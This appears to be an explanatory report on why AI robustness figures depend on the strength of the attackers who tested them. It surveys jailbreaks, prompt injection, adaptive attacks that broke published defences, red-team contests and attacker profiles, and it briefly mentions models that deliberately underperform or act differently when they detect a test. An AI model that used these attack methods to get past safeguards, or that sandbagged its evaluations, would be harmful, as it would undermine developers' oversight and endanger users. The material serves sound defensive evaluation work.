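# Adjusting AI robustness claims for the strength of the attackers who tested them

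## Why an unbroken defence may only have met a weak attacker

An AI system's robustness is how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can also act for their users by reading email, running code or visiting websites. Developers and outside testers measure robustness by attacking a system and counting how often the attacks succeed. The count depends on both the system and the attacker, so a low count can come from a good defence or a poor attack.

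### Attacks, defences and tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose wishes the attack goes against. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse, such as help making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, to turn the model against the user's wishes. The model may then send the user's private files to a stranger.

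Developers defend against both by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters, usually smaller models, that screen its inputs and outputs. The cheapest method is prompting, which adds standing text to each request, for example repeating the user's task to keep the model focused on it. Large developers combine methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that family of models, describes refusal training, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, a second model that reviews suspicious conversations, and bans for accounts that keep probing.

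A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system to test how well it holds. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether each attack succeeded. The results are usually summarised as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of either attack goals or attempts judged to have succeeded. If a red team makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals, and succeeds once on each of eight goals and never on the other two, its ASR is 80% by goals but 0.8% by attempts. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that studies use the term differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence often fails to support conclusions drawn from comparing such rates.

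*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against jailbreaks, describes a typical test with human attackers. The researchers gave red teamers access to the defended model and eight harmful questions, and asked for one prompting strategy to draw detailed answers to all of them. A language model graded the answers against a rubric, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. The researchers classed any attack that succeeded on more than five questions as a high-risk vulnerability. A reusable jailbreak like this, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, is called a universal jailbreak, though studies set different thresholds.

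### Every rate belongs to a pair

Researchers commonly interpret a low attack success rate (ASR) as a sign of a strong defence. *DREAM* (2025), a framework for automated red teaming, includes this interpretation in its definition of the metric. The interpretation is fair if the attacker stays the same. When attackers vary, ASR depends on both the defence and the attacker, so a low rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the defence was strong or the attacker was weak.

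A public contest shows how much a test result can depend on the attacker. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 red teamers sent 5.7 million messages to a set of AI models, and 2.8% of those attempts produced a break. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model. A developer who had relied on one of the other 3,329 would have seen no breaks, even though the contest recorded 157,308 and all 24 ranked models were broken. Some of the unsuccessful participants may have sent only a few messages, but effort is part of an attacker's strength. The results also depended on the defence, with break rates ranging from 0.3% of attempts on the most resistant ranked model to 11.4% on the easiest to break.

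When the attacker is itself an AI model, it can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. In *CyberDual* (2026), AI attackers try to get flawed code past AI reviewers, and the scoring counts an attacker's refusals and invalid submissions as losses. Frequent refusals therefore lower the attack success rate without testing the reviewers. *CyberDual* also warns that models can deliberately underperform, so its reported rates are not an upper bound on what an attacker could do.

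The judge can distort the figure too. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that its testing program recorded a large number of successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching judges catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies as successes. If 5% of attempts truly succeed, such a judge reports an ASR of 33%, and only about one in seven of its reported successes is real. A judge that misses real successes makes the defence look better than it is. Because judges can err in either direction, Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

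### What a failed attack is worth

One verified break proves that a weakness exists, whether the attacker was an expert or a lucky beginner. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) gives the example of a model that once provides usable help with building a chemical weapon. That single instance may justify restricting access, and the developer does not need to know how often it would happen. But a failure to break a defence proves only that this particular search failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an empirical test can do for a defence is to "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

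A failed search for a break is still evidence that a system is sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the system was fragile. Suppose two red teams each test the same 100 systems, of which 50 are fragile and 50 are sound, and assume for simplicity that nobody can break a sound one. The weak team breaks a fragile system 20% of the time, so it breaks 10 and leaves 90 unbroken, of which 40 are fragile. A system that survives the weak team therefore still has a 44% chance of being fragile, only slightly below the 50% it started with. The strong team breaks a fragile system 90% of the time, so it breaks 45 and leaves 55 unbroken, of which 5 are fragile. Surviving the strong team lowers the chance to about 9%, though for any surviving system both teams would report the same result, that they found no break.

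Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the general rule, which is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let q₁ be the chance that the team breaks a fragile system and q₀ the chance that it breaks a sound one. After a test with no break,

odds of fragility after = odds of fragility before × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₀ at zero, a failed attack by the weak team multiplies the odds that the defence is breakable by 0.8, and a failed attack by the strong team multiplies them by 0.1. The result also depends on the starting odds, and even odds may be generous to the defence. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Davies (2025) reported a 100% success rate in breaking the systems tested, although the time needed had risen for some models from ten minutes to seven hours.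 Given that record, an evaluator might start with a 90% probability that the defence is breakable.

| Team that found no break | Chance that it breaks a fragile system | Chance of fragility afterwards, starting from 50% | Chance of fragility afterwards, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 44% | 88% |
| Strong | 90% | 9% | 47% |

From the more pessimistic start, a system that has withstood the strong team is still about as likely to be fragile as not.

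A developer could in principle make up for weak testers by hiring more of them, because ten or eleven failures by weak teams multiply the odds by about as much as one failure by the strong team. But this holds only if the failures are independent, and ten teams that all try the same published jailbreaks have in effect run one test. Similarly, Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial if the expert chooses each in light of the last, because the probes depend on one another. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur calls counting each probe separately the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formula in their own favour.

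The assumption that nobody breaks a sound system may also be wrong. If "sound" means "safe enough to release", a sound system can have a few obscure weaknesses, and a very strong team may find them. Kaur considers a procedure that breaks 90% of fragile systems and 85% of sound ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is fragile fall by only a third, so a 50% chance becomes 40%. A successful break would prove that the system has a weakness, but it would be even less informative about fragility, raising a 50% chance only to about 51%. How informative a team's failure is depends on the gap between the two rates. The gap is small for the weak team in the example because it breaks almost nothing, and small here because the procedure breaks almost everything.

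The 20% and the 90% are invented, and someone has to measure the real values. Testers can do this with a positive control, which means running the same attack on a system they already know to be breakable and recording how often it works. Kaur observes that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost none publish the resulting rate. *ACEA* (2026), a study that pits attacking programs against defending ones, gives an example of a control. Its attacker won 21 of 30 rounds against the weakest defence when that defence was guarding a permissive model, and none when it was guarding a different model. The wins show that the attacker was working and that the judge could register a success, so a malfunction in either does not explain the zero. They do not show that the attacker would have found a subtler weakness in the second model if one existed. A control can also overstate the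 testers' ability to find weaknesses if the real target behaves more cautiously when it detects a test.

### Attackers inside and outside the test

How much a failed attack shows about a defence depends heavily on the attacker, so a robustness figure needs to come with a description of the attacker. This description covers the attacker's access to the system, knowledge of the defence, skill, and budget of time, queries, compute or money. Access can range from seeing all of the model's internal workings to seeing only the text it returns.

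Whether the attacker responds to the defence matters as much as any of these. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence. Many benchmarks consist of static attacks, often jailbreaks that worked on older models, and the makers of a new defence may have trained it on those same examples. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence, usually by seeing what the defence blocks and changing the attack accordingly. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences, although the original papers for most of them gave attack success rates near zero.

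OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, faced several kinds of attacker within a few weeks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found completed 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with all safeguards running, and none after the company strengthened the safeguards. That zero is a result for a static attack, because the jailbreak was found by searching against the earlier safeguards and was not adapted to the new ones. UK AISI meanwhile found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones. Unlike real attackers, its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see immediately how the filters had labelled each message.

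Later that month the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a third result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its automated toolkit, which recombined known jailbreak techniques, found no universal jailbreak for the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using the toolkit would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. It described the result as "not a certificate of safety" and said that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. The findings are compatible because the testers had different access and methods, worked at different dates while OpenAI was still repairing weaknesses, and defined a universal jailbreak differently. An ordinary criminal working from outside may be unable to repeat UK AISI's success, though a skilled and patient one might still find a jailbreak that FAR.AI's toolkit missed.

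Developers know that their testers are not the people they are worried about. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on the same type of filter, acknowledges that its red teamers were only a subset of potential adversaries. They were also paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to look for anything worse. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to give the red team extra advantages to compensate for the greater effort that a real bad actor might make. Nasr and colleagues go further and assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, because they want to learn whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Yet they also grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers, and a developer deciding whether to release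 a model has to consider them as well as experts. Anyone reading a robustness figure therefore has to judge how far results from testers with a known profile apply to attackers who were not in the test.

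## How far robustness figures fall when attackers adapt

Researchers first saw the gap between static and adaptive attacks in image classifiers, which assign labels such as "cat" or "stop sign" to pictures. Groups published defences with good test results, and other groups broke them, often with small variations on known attacks. Recent defences for language models have looked strong for the same reasons, and their robustness figures often fall further when attackers adapt.

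### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual attack uses the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed a little. The attacker shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

The standard attack needs a usable gradient to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on hiding the gradient. Some added a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others changed each picture at random, so the gradient kept changing direction, or ran such long chains of computation that it shrank to nothing or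 grew without limit. The standard attack failed, and the defences' designers mistook its failure for robustness. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no useful gradient with smooth approximations and averaged over the random ones. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part.

One of the two defences that did not hide gradients trained the classifier on attacks that were continually recomputed against it as it learned. Nasr and colleagues still single out this kind of training as the one that gave image classifiers meaningful robustness, though only against the kinds of attack used in training.

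By 2020 most authors knew they should test their defences against adaptive attacks, but the robustness figures still fell. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the defences' authors had already tried adaptive attacks. Many had reused techniques that broke earlier defences without adapting those techniques to their own. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and concluded that nobody could fully automate adaptive attacks.

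Croce and Hein (2020) combined four different attacks that need no manual tuning into a suite called AutoAttack. They applied it to more than fifty published models, and in all but one case they measured lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack lies between a static and a fully adaptive attack, because it computes new pictures for each model but does not respond to the design of a particular defence. It gave the field a common minimum test, though a model that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for that model.

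Research on language models began without such a minimum. Text changes by whole words or fragments, so an attacker cannot adjust it gradually like a pixel, and gradient attacks on text are slow and unreliable. Many developers therefore tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues judge that this testing fell below the standard image researchers had reached a decade earlier.

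### Twelve language-model defences

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke belong to four families, and there is reason to expect each family to do well on a static test.

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. RPO adds a piece of text that its designers had optimised against known jailbreaks.
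- **Training.** The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks, so a test with similar examples resembled the training.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks. The first three learned from collections of known attacks and harmless prompts.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that an injection is likely to disturb. A static attack takes no account of the check.

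All the attacks followed the same cycle, in which the attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, keeps the best candidates and revises them. The team ran this cycle in four ways. It used a gradient method only against RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, a model made five attempts in each of 32 sessions for every test case, and the program updated the model's weights to favour attempts that scored well. The model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier candidates, as in an evolutionary algorithm, with up to 800 queries for each scenario. The fourth kind of attack came from people in a public competition.

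Against the jailbreak defences, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of the harmful requests with RPO and 100% with Circuit Breakers, while the gradient method succeeded on 96% with RPO. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every StruQ case tested. Data Sentinel's paper had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but the attacker bypassed it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

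The team tested the remaining eight defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office, travel and messaging tasks and encounters prompt injections in the material it reads. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on this benchmark, and the search attack raised it to 96%. The table gives results for the other seven on two underlying models, with each ASR expressed as a share of scenarios. The static column shows ASRs for one fixed attack template from AgentDojo, and the last column shows the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present.

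| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, static ASR | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search ASR | GPT-5 Mini, static ASR | GPT-5 Mini, search ASR | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
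| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

In the row without a defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the static template completely, so a developer who tested any of these seven defences on that model would have reported a perfect score and learned nothing about the defence. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the static test correctly ranked PIGuard above Spotlighting, but it gave MELON and PIGuard the same result, 0% attack success. The search attack then broke 89% of scenarios with MELON and 71% with PIGuard.

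PIGuard was relatively successful, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Part of its resistance may come from blocking material that the agent needed. Spotlighting did not impair ordinary use, but it gave Gemini-2.5 Pro almost no protection against search. It appeared to help GPT-5 Mini, where the attack success rate fell from 75% to 47%, but the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a good deal from run to run.

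Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker measurably in one case. With Llama-3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios without being told how it worked. When the team gave the attacking model full details of MELON, the rate rose by about 19 percentage points to 95%, so most of the attack's success did not depend on knowing the design.

### People against automated search

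More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission. Together they beat every challenge, succeeding 265 times against Spotlighting, 178 times against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 times against MELON.

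Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the automated tests. The search attack broke 69% of them, and the participants together broke all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because it counts hundreds of people as one attacker, while the search had a single run at each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, a developer who relied on the search attack would have declared nearly a third of these scenarios safe when participants had already broken them.

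Defences look different when measured by the share of submissions that succeeded rather than the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. In one scenario with Gemini-2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, though some attacks still succeeded. In another scenario, the rate on Gemini-2.5 Flash was 9.3% without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to make the model behind it easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects which participants tried each version and how often they resubmitted. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating the average participant as a measure of attack strength.

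### Smaller and more uneven gaps

More than one team has found this pattern. In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences and bypassed them all, with success rates above 50%, according to Munirathinam's summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Munirathinam, an independent developer of a detection tool, also attacked one of his own detectors. It caught 19 of 20 static attacks but none of 20 from an attacker who knew its scoring table.

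A more detailed comparison found smaller average gaps between static and adaptive attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo with two small open models. For each defence, they compared the highest attack success rate of any static attack with the highest of any of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these worst-case rates rose from 21.7% of test cases with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points, to about 24%.

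The averages hide large differences between defences. The table gives the worst cases on Qwen3-4B and includes RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, which the averages exclude.

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Worst static ASR | Worst adaptive ASR | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 11.3 |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 6.8 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 2.0 |
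| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 26.3 |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 44.3 |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 16.4 |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 24.0 |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 20.5 |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 4.2 |

Adaptive attacks changed the defences' ranking as well as their scores. Of the seven existing defences, PIGuard ranked second against the static attacks but joint fourth against the adaptive ones, while Prompt Sandwiching rose from fourth to second. The adaptive attacks broke PIGuard almost twice as often as Prompt Sandwiching, so a developer who chose between the two on static results would have picked the one that was weaker against adaptive attackers.

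These gaps have two flaws that work in opposite directions. The static figures come from 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are expensive, so the team ran them on only 40, chosen from cases in which at least one fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model. The adaptive attackers therefore had easier targets, which exaggerates the gap. However, the strongest adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of those 40 cases when no defence was present, even though all of them were known to be breakable. It was therefore not close to the strongest possible attack, and a better one would have widened the gap.

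Attackers described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength. Against the undefended Qwen3-4B, the six adaptive attacks had success rates between 17.5% and 57.5%. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 25% of the time in this study and 96% of the time in the study by Nasr and colleagues, who used a much larger model and allowed their search four times as many queries. Someone told only that the defence "was tested adaptively" would not know which figure applied.

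### Defences that kept some of their value

Some defences lost much less than others when attackers adapted, and one study contains both extremes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, one at a time, on Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. They attacked each safeguard with one fixed suffix added to every harmful request, and with prompts that a genetic search had optimised against that safeguard. A filter that looks for improbable text blocked every prompt with the suffix and none of the optimised ones. A guard model, a second language model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful, blocked 98% of the prompts with the suffix and 96% of the optimised ones.

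The difference carried through to the answers. The table shows the share of 300 attempts that produced a harmful one.

| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Fixed suffix | Optimised against the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 72% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 13% | 75% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 5% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% |

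On the static test, all four safeguards seemed useful, and two seemed perfect. Under the optimised attack, only the guard model made a large difference. The filter probably detects the odd wording of one attack, which is incidental and which an attacker can drop without losing anything. A guard model classifies the request by its meaning, which the attacker cannot easily change and still get the same help.

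Even so, the 3% was measured against only one attacker. Running the guard model on every candidate would have taken too much compute, so the search ran it only at intervals and had less guidance than it did against safeguards that needed less compute. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts on a thirtieth of the search budget. This attack was less successful overall, but the guard model let through 19%.

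A guard for AI agents prevented about four-fifths of successful attacks when they were prepared without regard to it, but only about half after the attacker adapted. In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the guard against malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to help with a task. The guard is itself a skill, which has the agent check each risky action against what the user asked for. In the first test, it cut the attack success rate from 48.2% to 10.4% for familiar types of risk, and from 60.6% to 11.5% for types not used in its development. After the attacking program had revised its attacks against the finished guard for three rounds, the success rate was 22.9% with the guard and 45.1% without it. A more persistent attacker would have had more than three rounds.

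*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tests a defence in which a model first reduces untrusted text to plain factual statements, and the system then labels each piece by how far to trust its source. The defended model resisted 94% of static injections, compared with 27% for the same model undefended. Against adaptive attackers, including one that had built a replica of the defence, the figure fell by only seven percentage points, to 87%. But the adaptive test used just 30 scenarios for each type of attacker, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 95%, so the data are consistent with anything from no loss to a fivefold rise in successful attacks.

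A second part of the same system needs no such measurement. Ordinary program code outside the model decides which actions to allow, based only on trusted instructions. Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text cannot authorise an action, by checking every combination of inputs up to a certain size and extending the result mathematically. The proof holds against any attacker as long as nobody has tampered with the code or the labels that mark each source. It does not cover what the model writes, and all the successful attacks changed only the text of an answer.

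Nasr and colleagues did not test a related type of defence, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, because their attack would have been certain to fail in most scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. How far a reader can rely on a guarantee of this kind depends on what it covers and assumes, not on the attacker's strength.

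RETA, which trains the agent to reason before each action about whether the action follows from the user's task, also held up well. No adaptive attack succeeded in more than 7.5% of cases on Qwen3-4B or 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The agent under attack still completed nearly as many of its users' tasks as the undefended agent, so it was not just refusing to act. But 7.5% of 40 cases is three cases, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The same attackers also failed in more than two in five of these cases when there was no defence.

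An experiment from the same study suggests that training against an adaptive attacker is not enough. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attacks that included those of one reinforcement-learning attacker, which had settled on a narrow set of successful tricks. The average ASR on unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but it rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on one family of these attacks, and a different adaptive attack still succeeded in 40% of cases. The model had learned to resist the attacker it was trained against, much as earlier defences had learned to resist a fixed list of attacks.

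Combining defences may help, but the test has to target the combination. Munirathinam wrote 20 attacks that all escaped one of his detectors, but his full set of detectors caught every one. He had adapted the attacks only to that one detector, so the result for the full set is closer to that of a static test. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to several combined filters, the attacks still got through.

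### When the attack finds nothing to improve on

An adaptive attack can have a 0% success rate because the defence is strong or because the optimisation never got started. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to treat such a result in *RAISED*. Their defence trains an agent to respond to text containing an injection as it would to the same text without one. On Gemma-4-12B, it reduced the success rate of static attacks on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, a published program that uses reinforcement learning to optimise injections against a given model.

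For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith's reward stayed at exactly zero. PISmith improves by comparing higher-scoring attempts with lower-scoring ones, so it cannot improve when every attempt scores zero. The team left these runs out of its results instead of reporting an adaptive ASR of 0%, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". It limited its claims to static attacks.

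The situation closely resembles one that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. In both cases the attacker lacks the signal needed to tell which changes are improvements, so the attack fails whether or not a successful input exists. Such an attack had almost no chance of breaking even a fragile system, so its failure barely changes the odds that the system is fragile. The right working rule is to treat the failure as no evidence of robustness, though this is slightly too strong in principle because a very fragile system would probably have yielded to one of the early guesses.

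The experiments by Nasr and colleagues show how late an attack's first sign of success can appear. Against Data Sentinel, their reinforcement-learning attacker's early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training it found a few texts that partly worked, and it then improved quickly until it had a reliable attack. If the team had stopped before finding those texts, it would have recorded a strong defence. To avoid this problem in the search attack, the team had another model grade each failed attempt from 1 to 10 for how close it came, because recording only success or failure would have reduced the search to random guessing.

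The same caution applies to some of the good figures for RETA. Two of the reinforcement learning attacks scored 0% against it on Qwen3-4B, which helps bring its average down to 2.9%. Those zeros may be due to RETA's strength or to an attacker that never received a reward. The 7.5% from the genetic search is more informative because that attack did make some progress. A zero is more meaningful if the tester also runs the same attack on the same budget against the undefended model, as a positive control, and publishes the attacker's scores throughout the run. Scores that rise and then level off short of success suggest that the defence held, but scores that stay at zero provide little evidence about it.

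### Whether one discount could correct static results

A reader can't correct every static result with a single adjustment, because the amount by which adaptation raises ASR varies widely. The average rise on Qwen3-4B, for example, is 20 percentage points. Adding that to PIGuard's static 5.7% gives an estimate of 26%, but the adaptive attacks reached 50%. Adding it to Prompt Sandwiching's 25.5% gives 46%, but they reached only 27.5%. Adding it to MetaSecAlign's published 2% gives 22%, but Nasr and colleagues measured 96%.

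Multiplying the static ASR by a fixed factor works no better. The worst-case ASR on Qwen3-4B grew by a factor of 1.1 for Prompt Sandwiching and almost 9 for PIGuard when the attacks changed from static to adaptive. Static results of zero most need correcting, but multiplying leaves them at zero. Nasr and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model and defence on AgentDojo, including models with no added defence. The static ASR was 0% in twelve of them, but the search ASR for those ranged from 47% to 89%.

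Collecting more gaps would not solve the problem, because the published ones are not a fair sample. Researchers who set out to break defences tend to pick ones they expect to break, and Tramèr and colleagues said they chose their thirteen to teach a method. Researchers who test their own defence have the opposite incentive. The small losses for RETA and Shkolnikov's system come from their developers' own tests, while most of the losses of about 90 points come from people attacking other people's work. An average over both groups would depend mainly on how many papers of each kind it included.

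The gap for a given defence also depends on at least three other things. The first is how closely the static test resembles the attacks that shaped the defence, which explains why the filter for improbable text went from blocking everything to blocking nothing. The second is the strength of the adaptive attacker, which moved the guard model's figure from 3% to 19%. The third is the underlying model, since GPT-5 Mini had a static ASR of 0% before anyone added a defence. A correction would have to account for all three, and a static result alone provides none of them.

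A static result gives a minimum for how often attacks succeed. An adaptive attacker can also use the old attacks, so a defence that fails on 45% of them will do at least that badly against an adaptive attacker. Static tests can therefore rule out a defence with little effort. To show that a defence helps, a developer needs to run the same adaptive attack with and without it. In this comparison, Spotlighting made almost no difference for Gemini-2.5 Pro, where the attack succeeded 99% of the time with the defence and 100% without it. The guard model greatly improved Vicuna-7B's robustness, reducing the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%.

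## Describing and grading an attacker

The two results for MetaSecAlign showed that the word "adaptive" does not describe an attacker well enough. Cryptographers, safe makers and computer-security evaluators have tied their claims to fuller descriptions of the attacker for decades, and some have tried to express those descriptions as numbers.

### The parts of an attacker profile

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can compute gradients from them. At the middle level, the attacker sees the output scores (the probabilities the model gives to each possible next piece of text). At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished answer. Each step down rules out some methods. Gradient attacks, for example, need the weights.

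Greater access does not guarantee a stronger attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three attacks on nine open models. One used gradients, which require access to the model's weights, another had a language model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third picked from eight ready-made templates. On the final version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu3, the gradient attack succeeded on 54% of harmful requests within ten steps, the rewriting attack on 79% and the templates on 90%. The gradient attack did not beat either of the others on any of the nine models. But it usually runs for 500 steps, so the comparison shows little about what an attacker with the weights could achieve in a longer run.

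An attacker without the target model's weights can also develop attacks on a different model and then use them on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised gradient attacks on one open model and used them on another, where the attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. "No access to the weights" is therefore an incomplete description of an attacker who had the weights of a similar model.

Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt, and it can vary while access to the model stays the same. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, their search attack received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. If a change of wording lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.90, the attacker knows to continue in that direction. With only a verdict of "blocked", the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The success rates against the filters therefore apply to an attacker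 with better feedback than most customers of a commercial chatbot would have.

Knowledge of the defence matters most when the defence relies on a secret, as MELON did. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design, following a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. They recommend that companies give their human red teams the details of every defence in the system. A test without those details can still be useful, but its result may no longer hold if the design leaks.

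Skill is the hardest part to record. Job titles and years of experience are poor measures of it, because an expert in network security may be a beginner at jailbreaks. A list of comparable systems the team has broken, with the conditions for each, is more informative.

An attacker can partly substitute time, queries and compute for one another, and each is easy to miscount. In the experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, ten steps of the template attack sent ten prompts to the target, while ten steps of the gradient attack tried 1,280 candidate texts on it, 128 per step. The team therefore also counted floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation, because their number does not depend on the hardware. Against a commercial service, each query also gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker and close the account, a risk that compute does not measure.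 Testers who are exempt from bans can try many things that a real attacker could try only once.

A test report with the following entries would let a reader judge which attackers its result applies to.

| Part of the profile | What to record |
|---|---|
| Access | Weights, output scores or text only, and any similar models used for practice |
| Knowledge | Which documents about the defence the attacker had |
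| Feedback | What came back after each attempt, such as a verdict, a score or a monitor's reasoning |
| Skill | Earlier breaks of comparable systems, or the model and version of an automated attacker |
| Time | Working hours, including preparation, and the dates of the test |
| Queries | Number of texts the target processed, and whether bans applied |
| Compute | Total operations or GPU hours, including failed runs and training of the attacker |

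### Claims that come with an attacker attached

Cryptographers have the most exact way of doing this, which they call concrete security. Bellare, Kilian, Rogaway and others developed it in the 1990s. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if, for every attacker A that runs for time t or less,

Pr[A breaks the scheme] ≤ ε.

Fuller versions also limit the number of queries. Suppose the only way to break a cipher is to guess its key, a random string of 128 bits. An attacker who tries a trillion keys per second for a century will have tried about one in 10¹⁷ of the possible keys, so if t is that century of guessing, ε is about 10⁻¹⁷.

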